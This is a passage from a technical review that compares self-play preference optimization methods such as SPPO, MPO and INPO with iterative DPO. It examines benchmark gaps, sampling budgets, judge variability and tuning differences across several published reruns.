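The two methods may not have sampled the same number of answers. Iterative DPO drew eight per prompt. SPPO was run from its official code, and the number of answers it drew is not reported, but the original SPPO experiments used five. If Zhang and colleagues kept that setting, the two methods made nearly the same number of preference queries, but DPO had more answers to choose from. Under the same idealized assumptions as before, the expected gap between the best and worst answers is 2.8 standard deviations for eight answers and 2.3 for five. This mismatch would probably have favored DPO, so it is unlikely to explain SPPO's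 lead on AlpacaEval. Differences in batch size and learning-rate schedule between the two codebases might explain it.

### A rerun on Gemma-2-9B

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes MNPO, in which the policy plays against several opponents at once, such as a weighted mixture of its own earlier versions. The researchers are a different group from SPPO's inventors. They trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge.

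| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO with earlier versions as opponents | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

SPPO scores 1.6 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval and 1.7 points lower on Arena-Hard, where it also scores below the starting model. Both gaps are smaller than their unpaired standard errors, about 2.5 and 3.1 points respectively.

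The budgets are hard to compare because Wu, Huang and colleagues don't state how many answers SPPO sampled, which model ranked them, or whether DPO was repeated in rounds. SPPO again came from its official code, and DPO from a standard Hugging Face trainer. Their dataset already contained answers to its roughly 60,000 prompts, so DPO may have trained once on those. In that case, SPPO had the advantage of fresh answers in later rounds and still did worse on Arena-Hard.

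MNPO received far more tuning than DPO or SPPO. The paper reports a search over six values for each of two weights on earlier policies and five values of the step-size parameter, or 180 combinations if all were crossed. It reports no search for DPO or SPPO. The difference in tuning makes MNPO's lead over both hard to interpret, but it doesn't clearly favor either baseline over the other.

In a side experiment, MNPO scored 54.34 on AlpacaEval, almost exactly the same as DPO, when its only opponent was the policy from the previous round. Adding a second opponent raised the score to 57.27, and a third raised it to 57.42.

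Wu, Huang and colleagues also scored several of the models, though not SPPO, with three judges. The gaps between models varied a lot from judge to judge. DPO's gain over the starting model was 0.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo, 1.9 with GPT-4.1 and 4.0 with GPT-5-mini. INPO's lead over DPO was 1.0, 3.9 and 2.2 points with the same three judges. SPPO's lead of 1.6 points could easily double or disappear with another judge.

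They repeated these evaluations three times, and DPO's score under GPT-5-mini had a standard deviation of 0.34. That figure probably leaves out variation between training runs. The starting model, which they did not train, also has a standard deviation, so the repeats seem to cover only generating and judging the answers.

### Copied scores and new measurements in S-SPPO

SPPO trains on the estimated size of each win, so it suffers if the ranker is overconfident. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gives one answer a decisive win over another that means almost the same thing. Their method reduces the training target for such pairs. If $S$ is the similarity between the winning and losing answers according to a small text-embedding model, the new target uses

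$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\left(\hat P - \tfrac12\right)$$

in place of the estimated win rate $\hat P$. An answer with a win rate of 0.82 normally has a target log-ratio of 320 at SPPO's step size. If the similarity is 0.9, the adjusted win rate is 0.532 and the target falls to 32. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart.

Chen and colleagues followed SPPO's setup, with PairRM as ranker, five answers per prompt and three rounds. They state that they took SPPO's scores from the SPPO paper where these were available. They say they implemented iterative DPO themselves, but its AlpacaEval scores match those in the SPPO paper to two decimal places in every round. A new run would sample different answers and almost certainly give different scores. The 6.2-point gap between the two methods in the third round is therefore best counted once,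 as the SPPO paper's result.

They also list a second DPO model, which Snorkel trained from the same Mistral model over three rounds with PairRM. SPPO leads it by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval, 2.6 on Arena-Hard and 0.01 on MT-Bench. The other DPO run's MT-Bench score fell from the starting model's 7.51 to 7.09, while Snorkel's model reached 7.58, which suggests that something went wrong in the other run.

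Chen and colleagues re-evaluated SPPO's released checkpoints with a different version of the AlpacaEval judge. The third-round Mistral model scored 34.9 instead of 28.5, and the third-round Llama-3-8B model 44.8 instead of 38.8. Answers were also longer on average in the new evaluation, so changes in generation may account for part of the difference. These shifts of about six points are as large as the gap between SPPO and DPO in the original paper, so subtracting an old DPO score from a new SPPO score would be a serious mistake.

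On Llama-3-8B, SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose from 31.7 to 38.8 between the first and third rounds, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8. The 1.2-point fall is well within sampling error, though Chen and colleagues call it a "severe performance collapse". A large gain on AlpacaEval can therefore come without any gain on Arena-Hard. On Mistral-7B, both scores rose.

Chen and colleagues' timings help show how long SPPO trains. One round of SPPO on Llama-3-8B took about 66 minutes on eight H100 processors, with about 49 minutes for generating and ranking answers and 16 for training. Like SPPO's inventors, Chen and colleagues give the number of epochs as 18. However, eight H100s can perform at most about 8 million trillion operations in 16 minutes, and 18 epochs on 20,000 prompts, with two 500-token answers each, would take about 17 million trillion. Even with answers half as long,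 18 epochs would slightly exceed the limit. One epoch with the longer answers needs only about 1 million trillion. In this rerun, at least, training must have stopped well before 18 epochs, which makes it more plausible that it did in the original experiments too.

### The gaps side by side

Each of the last three columns gives SPPO's score minus DPO's. K is the number of answers per prompt.

| Source | Starting model | K | Rounds | Main judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
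|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, no preference training | DPO 8, SPPO unstated | DPO 3, SPPO unstated | GPT-4 Turbo | +4.3 | −0.4 | −0.03 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO 8, SPPO unstated | DPO 3, SPPO unstated | GPT-4 Turbo | +3.8 | +0.8 | +0.07 |
| Wu, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | Unstated | Unstated | GPT-5-mini | +1.6 | −1.7 | −0.01 |
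| Chen and colleagues, scores from 2024 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 5 | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | +6.2 | No DPO score | +0.50 |
| Chen and colleagues, Snorkel's DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | SPPO 5, DPO unstated | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | +2.1 | +2.6 | +0.01 |

SPPO leads in every row on AlpacaEval, the only benchmark where the sign of the difference is consistent. In the first three rows, which are the independent reruns, its average lead is 3.2 points, about half the gap after three rounds in the original SPPO paper. The standard error is about 1.4 points if the three leads are treated as statistically independent, but this is only a rough guide because all three reruns use the same 805 instructions and one training run per method.

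The Arena-Hard difference averages −0.4 points across the same three reruns, with a standard error of about 1.8, which is compatible with no difference and with a modest lead for either method. The MT-Bench gaps in these rows are all below 0.1, too small to interpret.

Answer length could explain part of the disagreement between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, because only the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for it. If DPO's answers were longer than SPPO's, the correction would help SPPO on AlpacaEval only. Snorkel's DPO model fits this explanation. Its answers average 2,736 characters and SPPO's average 2,163, and SPPO leads it by 2.1 points with the correction but only 0.8 without. The DPO model from the SPPO paper doesn't fit, because its answers were about as long as SPPO's and it trailed by even more without the correction. The two rerun papers don't report answer lengths with their scores,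 so this explanation remains a guess.

Tests that need no model as judge avoid this problem. SPPO scored higher than DPO on IFEval in all three reruns, by 3.1, 1.5 and 2.5 points. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the unpaired standard error is close to 3 points and each of these gaps could be noise, but the agreement across starting models is weak evidence for SPPO. In the run from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, both methods lowered the score, from 47.6 to 43.0 with SPPO and 41.5 with DPO.

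SPPO also led on TruthfulQA each time, by 2.3, 1.3 and 0.2 points. It trailed on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 0.8, 0.1 and 3.0 points. The differences on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were below one point and did not consistently favor either method. These results show no sign of a general improvement in knowledge or reasoning.

### Ten epochs for every method

The comparison by Zhou and colleagues includes neither SPPO nor DPO, but it handles training length and checkpoint choice better than the experiments above. They compared their own method, EGPO, with five others. For every method, they started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that they had fine-tuned on example answers, and trained it for ten epochs on prompts from a safety dataset. They then picked each method's two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the starting model and compared these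 checkpoints directly.

| Method | Best two epochs | Win rate against the starting model | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 5 and 8 | 76.9%, 77.4% | |
| Online mirror descent | 6 and 8 | 72.8%, 71.8% | 56–58% |
| Nash-MD, IPO form | 8 and 10 | 72.8%, 72.9% | 53–56% |
| MPO | 7 and 8 | 71.9%, 70.2% | 51–53% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the current policy | 6 and 9 | 66.8%, 66.3% | 65–66% |
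| Nash-MD, policy-gradient form | 4 and 8 | 55.2%, 55.1% | 74% |

Methods can peak at different times, so comparing final checkpoints puts those that peak early at a disadvantage. Iterative DPO's AlpacaEval score, for example, fell in the third round. This comparison avoids the problem by training every method for ten epochs and selecting from ten checkpoints for each. Ten epochs may still have been too few for Nash-MD in its IPO form, since one of its best checkpoints came from the last epoch.

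The number of samples may not have been equal across methods. In the online mirror descent version, the loss for one prompt uses three answers and two preference queries, while online IPO with pairs from the current policy can use a simpler formula that needs two answers and one query. A fair test of sample efficiency would have to account for these differences and for EGPO's two steps per update.

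The two versions of Nash-MD implement the same intended update in different ways, but their win rates against the starting model are almost 18 points apart, far more than the differences among EGPO, online mirror descent, MPO and the better version of Nash-MD. The weaker version came from a public library in which Zhou and colleagues found and fixed a bug that made some models sample from the wrong policy. A group that runs someone else's code as a baseline could easily miss such an error, and the resulting gap would look like a difference between algorithms.

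The source of the training pairs also matters. Online mirror descent and the other online IPO method use closely related losses, but online mirror descent draws its pairs from a much more varied distribution of answers. It won 58 to 59% of direct comparisons. Iterative DPO could also train on more varied answers, so a test of self-play against DPO should give both methods the same sampling temperature and number of samples.

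The same model ranked answers during training, judged which checkpoints to keep and judged the final comparisons. That is appropriate for measuring progress towards the Nash policy under that model's preferences, but it can't show whether the answers improved in any other judge's view. Zhou and colleagues left out SPPO and optimistic mirror descent (ONPO), a 2025 successor to INPO, because neither is designed for the game with a KL penalty. In theory ONPO approaches the Nash policy of the game without a penalty faster than SPPO does, though the guarantee covers only its average policy. The reason for leaving them out is sound for comparing convergence rates but weaker for comparing win rates. The win rate between two trained models can be measured whether or not either was trained with a penalty, so the same ten-epoch test could have included SPPO and iterative DPO.

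## Experiments that change one budget at a time

SPPO, INPO and MPO each differ from iterative DPO in several ways, so comparing complete training runs cannot show which difference produced a gain. Some experiments vary one budget and hold the others roughly constant. Most test only DPO or only one self-play method, but they help show which budgets an experimenter has to match closely.

### Win rates from two answers or five

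Wu and colleagues tested how precisely SPPO needs to know each answer's win rate. After selecting the best and worst of five answers as usual, they estimated the win rates from these two alone instead of all five. The winner's estimate becomes

$$\hat P(y_w \succ \pi_t|x) = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + P(y_w \succ y_l|x)\right)$$

and the loser's follows in the same way. The results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

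| Round | Length-controlled, five answers | Length-controlled, two | Raw, five | Raw, two | Characters per answer, five | Characters per answer, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.79 | 23.85 | 23.51 | 23.53 | 1,855 | 1,948 |
| 2 | 26.89 | 26.91 | 27.62 | 27.24 | 2,019 | 1,999 |
| 3 | 28.53 | 28.26 | 31.02 | 28.22 | 2,163 | 1,961 |

The length-controlled scores are almost the same after the second and third rounds, and the first-round gap is less than half its unpaired standard error. The raw win rates differ by 2.8 points after the final round, about 1.2 standard errors. By then, the model trained on five-answer estimates also writes longer answers, which the judge tends to score higher.

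Using two answers instead of five makes SPPO's targets smaller as well as noisier. An answer that is certain to win gets an estimated win rate of 0.9 with five answers but only 0.75 with two, so its target log-ratio falls from 400 to 250. If the five answers have scores one point apart, the best one gets 0.81 with five and 0.74 with two. The smaller targets may explain why answers lengthened less. If so, a smaller step size might have the same effect.

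The test saved no preference queries, but it suggests a version of SPPO that would use fewer. The six-query tournament for five answers could choose the pair, and a seventh query comparing those two would supply the label. The choice of pair would be less reliable, though, and Wu and colleagues did not test that.

SPPO still finished 6.0 points ahead of the iterative DPO baseline in the same paper when its win rates were estimated from two answers, so precise win rates can't account for much of its lead. The loss, step size and tuning remain possible causes.

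### More samples per prompt

Drawing more answers helps any method that trains on the best and worst of them. If the answers' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the expected gap between the best and worst of $K$ answers is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Big[1-\Phi(x)^K-\big(1-\Phi(x)\big)^K\Big]\,dx$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a score falls below $x$. The expression in brackets is the chance that $x$ lies between the worst and best scores, which fails only if all $K$ scores fall on the same side of $x$.

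| K | Expected gap between best and worst | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 1.87 |

Going from two answers to five doubles the gap, but going from five to eight adds only 22%. These figures are for the ranker's scores, which measure quality imperfectly. If the scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, the expected gap in quality is only 70% as large. With a correlation of 0.85, ranking five answers would give about the same expected gap in quality as ranking eight with the weaker ranker.

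Wang and colleagues compared iterative DPO with MPO and varied $K$, the number of answers per prompt, for iterative DPO. They started every method from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and scored the results on MixEval-Hard, which combines real user queries with questions from older benchmarks. Iterative DPO did better with $K = 8$ than with $K = 4$, but MPO beat both versions. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, generally did worse than iterative DPO.

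Unusually, the sampling budget in this comparison favored DPO. In one pass through 30,000 prompts, iterative DPO with eight answers per prompt draws 240,000 answers, while MPO draws 90,000. The rankers also seem similar in quality. Averaged over the four categories of RewardBench, MPO's preference model scores 87.0 and DPO's reward model 86.3.

The tuning was less even, because Wang and colleagues ran iterative DPO with a public library's default settings, changing only the maximum length. MPO also generates new answers for every training batch, so it trains on fresher data than iterative DPO. The result is evidence that MPO can use samples more efficiently than this DPO setup, but the advantage may not come from the game.

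Drawing more samples per prompt may also help less than the reward gap between the best and worst answers suggests. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) varied which answers DPO trains on and found that performance rises with the quality of the preferred answer. Rejected answers worked best when their reward was about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. The paper therefore recommends using the highest-scoring of all $n$ samples as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring of only five randomly chosen samples as the rejected one.

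With 20 samples and normally distributed scores, this rule gives an expected gap of 3.0 standard deviations, compared with 3.7 for the best and worst of all 20, so it gives up some of the gap by design. The rule seems slightly inconsistent with the two-standard-deviation finding, because the lowest of five normally distributed scores averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The two would agree better if rewards had a long tail of very bad answers.

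Moving from five samples to eight raises the quality of the preferred answer by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If that quality is what matters, the mismatch between SPPO at $K=5$ and iterative DPO at $K=8$ is less serious than the 22% wider gap suggests.

Developers can also spend extra samples after training. Wu and colleagues had several models write 16 answers to each AlpacaEval instruction and used PairRM to pick one:

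| Model | One answer | Best of 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the starting model | 17.11 | 22.45 | 5.34 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.39 | 29.97 | 3.58 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 3.60 |

After three rounds of training, Wu and colleagues' own DPO model with one sample scored about the same as the starting model with 16. Snorkel's DPO model and SPPO gained equally from the extra samples, so SPPO kept its lead of about two points. But Snorkel's model with 16 samples beat SPPO with one, so unequal sampling can reverse the order.

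### How often to draw new answers

How fresh the samples are is a separate budget from how many there are. A method could draw SPPO's 300,000 answers all at the start, in three rounds, or a few at every training step. The schedule determines how much the policy has changed since it generated the answers it is training on.

Scores reported by round don't isolate the effect of fresher answers. SPPO, INPO and MPO all use new prompts in each round, so a later policy has trained on more prompts as well as on fresher answers. To isolate freshness, an experiment would have to keep the prompts fixed and vary only the number of rounds they are split into.

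*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) sets up such a test with semi-online DPO, in which the model that generates answers receives the latest trained weights once every $s$ gradient steps. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and becomes ordinary iterative DPO when $s$ is large enough.

The methods compared so far differ widely in $s$. If SPPO trains for one epoch per round, $s$ is about 310 for both SPPO and the iterative DPO baseline from the same paper. MPO takes four gradient steps on each batch of answers, so its $s$ is 4, and for Nash-MD it is 1. Batch sizes differ, so these values are only roughly comparable, but if freshness matters, the gap between 4 and 310 is large enough to affect the results.

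DPO does not seem to need answers sampled from the very latest version of the model. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) cites Lanchantin et al. (2025) as showing that semi-online training is as effective as fully online training. It uses semi-online DPO to train a protein-design model, partly because it is easier to generate and score answers in large batches.

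*Humanline* (2025) reports that sampling answers at every step of online DPO was slower, cost more and gave worse results, so its version samples less often. Offline and online DPO train on about the same amount of data there, but the online version sees more varied prompts, which could give it an extra advantage.

Reinforcement-learning methods are thought to need fresher data. One such method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* treats GRPO as requiring answers generated by the current policy, and leaves training on older answers to future work.

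*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) addresses that question by comparing ordinary GRPO at 4 and at 1,024 updates per batch of generated data with a modified version, μ-GRPO, at 1,024. Over 4,096 updates, μ-GRPO generates answers only four times, with more updates between generations than in one epoch of an SPPO round. The paper argues that GRPO tolerates old data well enough to make this schedule practical, and that the schedule saves memory and synchronization time. If so, reinforcement learning and methods that work in rounds are less distinct than they seemed in 2024.

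These studies make it less likely that MPO beat iterative DPO only because it used fresher answers. They do not rule this out, because DPO rounds in chat training can be long and the best interval may depend on the learning rate.

Changing the number of rounds can also change the reference policy. In *Humanline*, each round starts by loading both the policy and the reference from the last checkpoint, so more frequent rounds also mean a more recent reference. With a more recent reference, the policy can move further from the original model over the whole run. Unless the answers and the reference are updated on separate schedules, a benefit from more rounds could come from newer answers or from a newer reference.

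### Easy and hard prompts

Two runs with the same number of prompts can differ a good deal in how useful those prompts are. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers, then trained on that pair with the DPO loss. They call this self-play because the policy learns from its own answers, but the procedure is the same as one round of iterative DPO.

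A prompt's difficulty here is the average reward of ten answers sampled from the policy, with a low average meaning a hard prompt. The measure seems to work in practice. When GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 200 prompts from each quarter of the ranking, its ratings fell into the same quarter more than 85% of the time. It wasn't obvious that it would work, because a Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, which doesn't force scores for different prompts onto a common scale.

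Difficulty also carries over between models to some extent. The difficulty rankings for two policies had a correlation of about 0.68. Each policy's hardest quarter contained about 15,000 prompts, and more than 9,000 prompts were in both, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

Xiao and colleagues then trained on the hardest quarter of the 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts and, in three separate runs, on equally large random samples of the others. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores:

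| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The choice of prompts made a difference of 5.3 points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, but almost none for the third. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can handle hard prompts. Capability here can't simply mean size, because the Tulu and Llama models both have 8 billion parameters.

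The three repeated runs also give a rare estimate of how much scores vary between training runs. The standard deviations were 1.3 points for Tulu, 0.3 for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama, and some of this variation comes from the different prompt samples. Three runs are too few to determine a standard deviation precisely, but these figures suggest that the one point assumed earlier for illustration was about right.

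In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues kept only 30% of the prompts, either the easiest or a random selection:

| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

Removing 70% of the prompts at random lowered AlpacaEval scores by only about one point, though Tulu's Arena-Hard score fell by 4.7. The number of prompts can therefore vary considerably with little effect on AlpacaEval, at least within a single round of DPO.

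Keeping only the easiest prompts gave higher scores than using all of them. But Xiao and colleagues varied the share of prompts kept from 10% to 50% on Tulu, and AlpacaEval performance peaked at 30%, so the AlpacaEval gains probably come partly from choosing the share on the test itself. The Arena-Hard gains over the full set, 1.3 and 1.9 points, are well within sampling error.

Training on fewer prompts takes less compute, which Xiao and colleagues count as a saving, but ranking all 61,000 prompts by difficulty takes ten answers each. That is 610,000 answers, twice as many as SPPO draws in three rounds. By the same rough figures as before, for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 500-token answers, the full run takes about 130 trillion operations per prompt and the pruned run about 170 trillion. Estimating difficulty from the five answers already needed for training would reduce the pruned run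 to about 90 trillion but make the ranking less stable.

On Tulu, Xiao and colleagues picked the preferred answer for the hardest prompts from 20 samples instead of five, in two versions that applied this to different shares of the prompts. These versions scored 33.6 and 33.2, compared with 34.4 when every prompt had five samples. Taking the preferred answers from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 34.4 and 26.1. Xiao and colleagues conclude that poor preferred answers do not cause the problem with hard prompts. That seems too strong, because sampling error could hide a gain of two or three points, but the extra samples certainly brought no large benefit.

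Their full run from Mistral can also be compared with SPPO, since both started from the same model, used the UltraFeedback prompts and drew about 300,000 answers in total. One round of DPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 29.2 on AlpacaEval, while three rounds of SPPO with PairRM reached 28.5. The starting model scored 17.6 in one paper and 17.1 in the other, so the evaluations seem closely comparable.

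The 0.7-point difference is too small to show that DPO was better, but the result does show that iterative DPO with a different, larger ranker can reach SPPO's score with the same number of samples and fewer rounds. That ranker used more compute, about 40 trillion operations to score five answers compared with 8 trillion for ten PairRM queries, and SPPO might also have scored higher with it.

### A fixed or a moving opponent

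Wang and colleagues tested the self-play part of MPO more directly. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on example answers, then trained it for safety with and without self-play, using the same number of prompts. They scored the results with a public cost model not used in training, where lower scores mean safer answers.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 |
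| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

GPT-4o's verdicts matched these scores. The full version of MPO beat the starting model on 79.5% of questions and lost on 9.6%. The version without self-play won 30.1%, lost 15.7% and tied on the rest. The percentages correspond to a test of only 83 questions, but the difference in wins is too large to be noise.

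The version without self-play seems to have stopped improving early. If MPO replaces its opponent once per round, both versions train against the starting model throughout the first round and should learn at about the same rate. But after training on all the prompts, the version without self-play scored close to what MPO had scored after a third of them.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the opponent. A simpler explanation is that a weak opponent stops providing useful information. Suppose the preferences follow from Bradley-Terry scores. When the policy and its opponent are evenly matched, raising an answer's score by one point increases its win rate by about 23 percentage points. Once the policy is four points ahead, the same improvement adds only about 1.1 percentage points, because the answer already wins about 98% of the time. The KL penalty does not weaken, so it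 can easily cancel the remaining incentive to improve.

A moving opponent keeps the comparisons close as the policy improves, but iterative DPO already does this by comparing answers from the current policy with each other. The run without self-play therefore doesn't represent iterative DPO well, and the gain of 7.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't estimate self-play's advantage over iterative DPO.

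The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent, because MPO uses one stored copy of the policy as both the opponent and the reference for the KL penalty, so replacing the copy changes both. If Wang and colleagues removed self-play by never replacing that copy, the penalty also kept pulling the policy back towards the original model. In a separate test, they held the reference fixed throughout training, and this also gave clearly worse results. They don't say whether the opponent kept changing in that test.

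Separating the two effects would require one run with a fixed opponent and an updated reference, and another with an updated opponent and a fixed reference. If most of the gain came from updating the reference, iterative DPO could have the same benefit, since it commonly updates its reference every round.

How MPO applies the penalty mattered almost as much as the opponent. Wang and colleagues also ran MPO-RT, which subtracts the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, a change they describe as theoretically equivalent. After three rounds of self-play, MPO-RT scored −4.81 on PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.6 points worse than MPO and barely better than MPO without self-play. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because they set the penalty coefficient to 0.02 for MPO-RT and 0.2 for MPO.

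## How much depends on the quality of the iterative DPO baseline

A lead over iterative DPO is weak evidence for self-play if the DPO run was poor. Groups that start from the same model and use the same ranker can still get scores several points apart because they choose different training settings. For both SPPO and INPO, a DPO model trained by another group can serve as a second baseline.

### Snorkel's DPO model and SPPO

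Wu and colleagues modelled their experiments on Snorkel AI's public DPO checkpoint. Snorkel had started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, sampled five answers to each of 20,000 prompts, ranked them with PairRM and trained with DPO on the best and worst answers. It repeated this for three rounds, each starting from the latest model. Wu and colleagues used Snorkel's prompt split and selection rule for both SPPO and their own DPO run.

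| Measure | Starting model | DPO by Wu and colleagues, round 3 | Snorkel's DPO | SPPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 17.11 | 22.30 | 26.39 | 28.53 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 14.72 | 23.39 | 30.22 | 31.02 |
| Characters per answer | 1,676 | 2,189 | 2,736 | 2,163 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6 | Not reported | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.09 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| GSM8K | 41.93 | 32.30 | 36.77 | 42.68 |
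| MMLU | 59.15 | 59.00 | 60.83 | 58.45 |
| Average of six academic tests | 65.74 | 64.52 | 66.31 | 66.40 |

SPPO's length-controlled win rate is 6.23 points higher than that of the DPO model trained by Wu and colleagues, but only 2.14 points higher than that of Snorkel's DPO model. The smaller lead is about one unpaired standard error, as is the 2.6-point lead on Arena-Hard.

The two DPO runs differ by 4.09 points, more than the gap between SPPO and the better run, Snorkel's. The 4.09-point difference is only 1.9 unpaired standard errors, but Snorkel's model also scores higher on every other quality measure the table reports for both runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

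One argument for SPPO is that it reaches about the same raw AlpacaEval win rate as Snorkel's model, whose answers are 26% longer. If AlpacaEval's length correction is accurate, this is a real advantage. Arena-Hard offers some support, because its scores had no length correction and Snorkel's model still trailed SPPO there, even though its longer answers should have helped.

The academic averages are nearly equal, but the individual scores differ. Snorkel's model leads SPPO on five of the six tests, including a 2.4-point lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. SPPO leads only on GSM8K, by 5.9 points. Both gaps are well outside sampling error. DPO with PairRM seems to have damaged this model's arithmetic, while SPPO did not. Iterative DPO doesn't always have this effect. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it raised a Llama-3-8B model's GSM8K score from 73.4 to 81.3, slightly above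 SPPO's 80.9.

It is not clear why one DPO run went so much better. Snorkel AI trained each round with Hugging Face's recipe for Zephyr-7B-beta, an earlier chat model. Wu and colleagues chose their own settings by PairRM win rate, yet their DPO models lost to SPPO and IPO under PairRM in every round. Either they missed good settings for DPO, or DPO is worse at raising the PairRM win rate. Adding Snorkel's checkpoint to the PairRM comparison would help show which.

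Snorkel's score could also be somewhat lucky, since a company is likely to release a checkpoint that scored well. If SPPO's advantage over well-run DPO is around two points, these scores are too noisy to confirm it.

### A published DPO recipe and its rerun

Zhang and colleagues took their DPO baseline from *RLHF Workflow* (2024), in which Dong, Xiong and colleagues published a complete recipe for iterative DPO on Llama-3-8B. Both groups report scores for what should be the same three models. Each cell gives the score from Dong and colleagues first.

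| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 / 16.0 | 5.6 / 10.2 | 7.69 / 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | 31.3 / 28.3 | 29.1 / 24.2 | 8.46 / 8.22 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for comparison | 22.9 / 24.8 | 20.6 / 21.2 | 8.16 / 7.97 |

The rerun scored lower than the original on all three benchmarks. With the original scores as the baseline, INPO's lead with a reward model would fall from 9.3 points to 6.3 on AlpacaEval and from 10.5 to 5.6 on Arena-Hard. This comparison is fair only if the two groups trained and evaluated their models in the same way.

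Zhang and colleagues say they used the same starting model, but its two AlpacaEval scores differ by 5.8 points, far more than sampling error would allow. It does appear to have been the same model, because its scores were close on tests that need no judge. It scored 53.4 on TruthfulQA in both papers, and 74.2 and 73.4 on GSM8K. The AlpacaEval gap therefore probably comes from how the two groups generated or judged the answers.

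Judge settings can have effects of this size. Dong and colleagues' DPO model scored 37.2 instead of 31.3 under another AlpacaEval configuration. But the second group's AlpacaEval scores are higher for two of the models and lower for the DPO model, so a judge that scored every model higher can't explain the table. Either the rerun was weaker, or the change in evaluation affected some models more than others.

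The reward model appears to match, since Zhang and colleagues say they used the one from the recipe. Probably neither run used a length penalty. Dong and colleagues tested one in a separate experiment, which implies that their main run had none, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention one.

The original run and the rerun may have used different numbers of samples per prompt. Dong and colleagues describe choosing the best and worst of eight answers, but also report generating 16 for each of 20,000 prompts per round. If they ranked all 16, the original run had twice the sampling budget of the rerun. The expected gap between the best and worst answers would then be 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 for eight answers.

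INPO's lead is therefore probably smaller than 9.3 points, but these scores aren't enough to determine by how much. If the second group's evaluation also gave scores about two points higher, as it did for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the lead would be 4.4 points, and INPO stays ahead under the other adjustments too.

Dong and colleagues add that higher scores are possible, such as 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, and link them to the choice of starting checkpoint and to more epochs. The AlpacaEval figure is higher than INPO's best of 42.6. But they warn that academic scores then drop significantly, and they chose their published model by having people look at its answers to random prompts. INPO's academic average rose from 55.5 to 60.0. A developer who cared only about AlpacaEval could evidently have built a DPO baseline that scored much higher on it but was a worse model.

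### β and the learning rate

The coefficient β determines how far apart DPO pushes two answers before easing off. Let $g$ be the gap between the raw log-ratios of the winning and losing answers. The push is proportional to $1-\sigma(\beta g)$, which falls to half its initial value when $\beta g = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. With the squared losses, the push falls to half its initial value when the gap is halfway to its target.

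| Method and setting | Gap at which the push has halved |
|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 (Dong and colleagues) | 11 |
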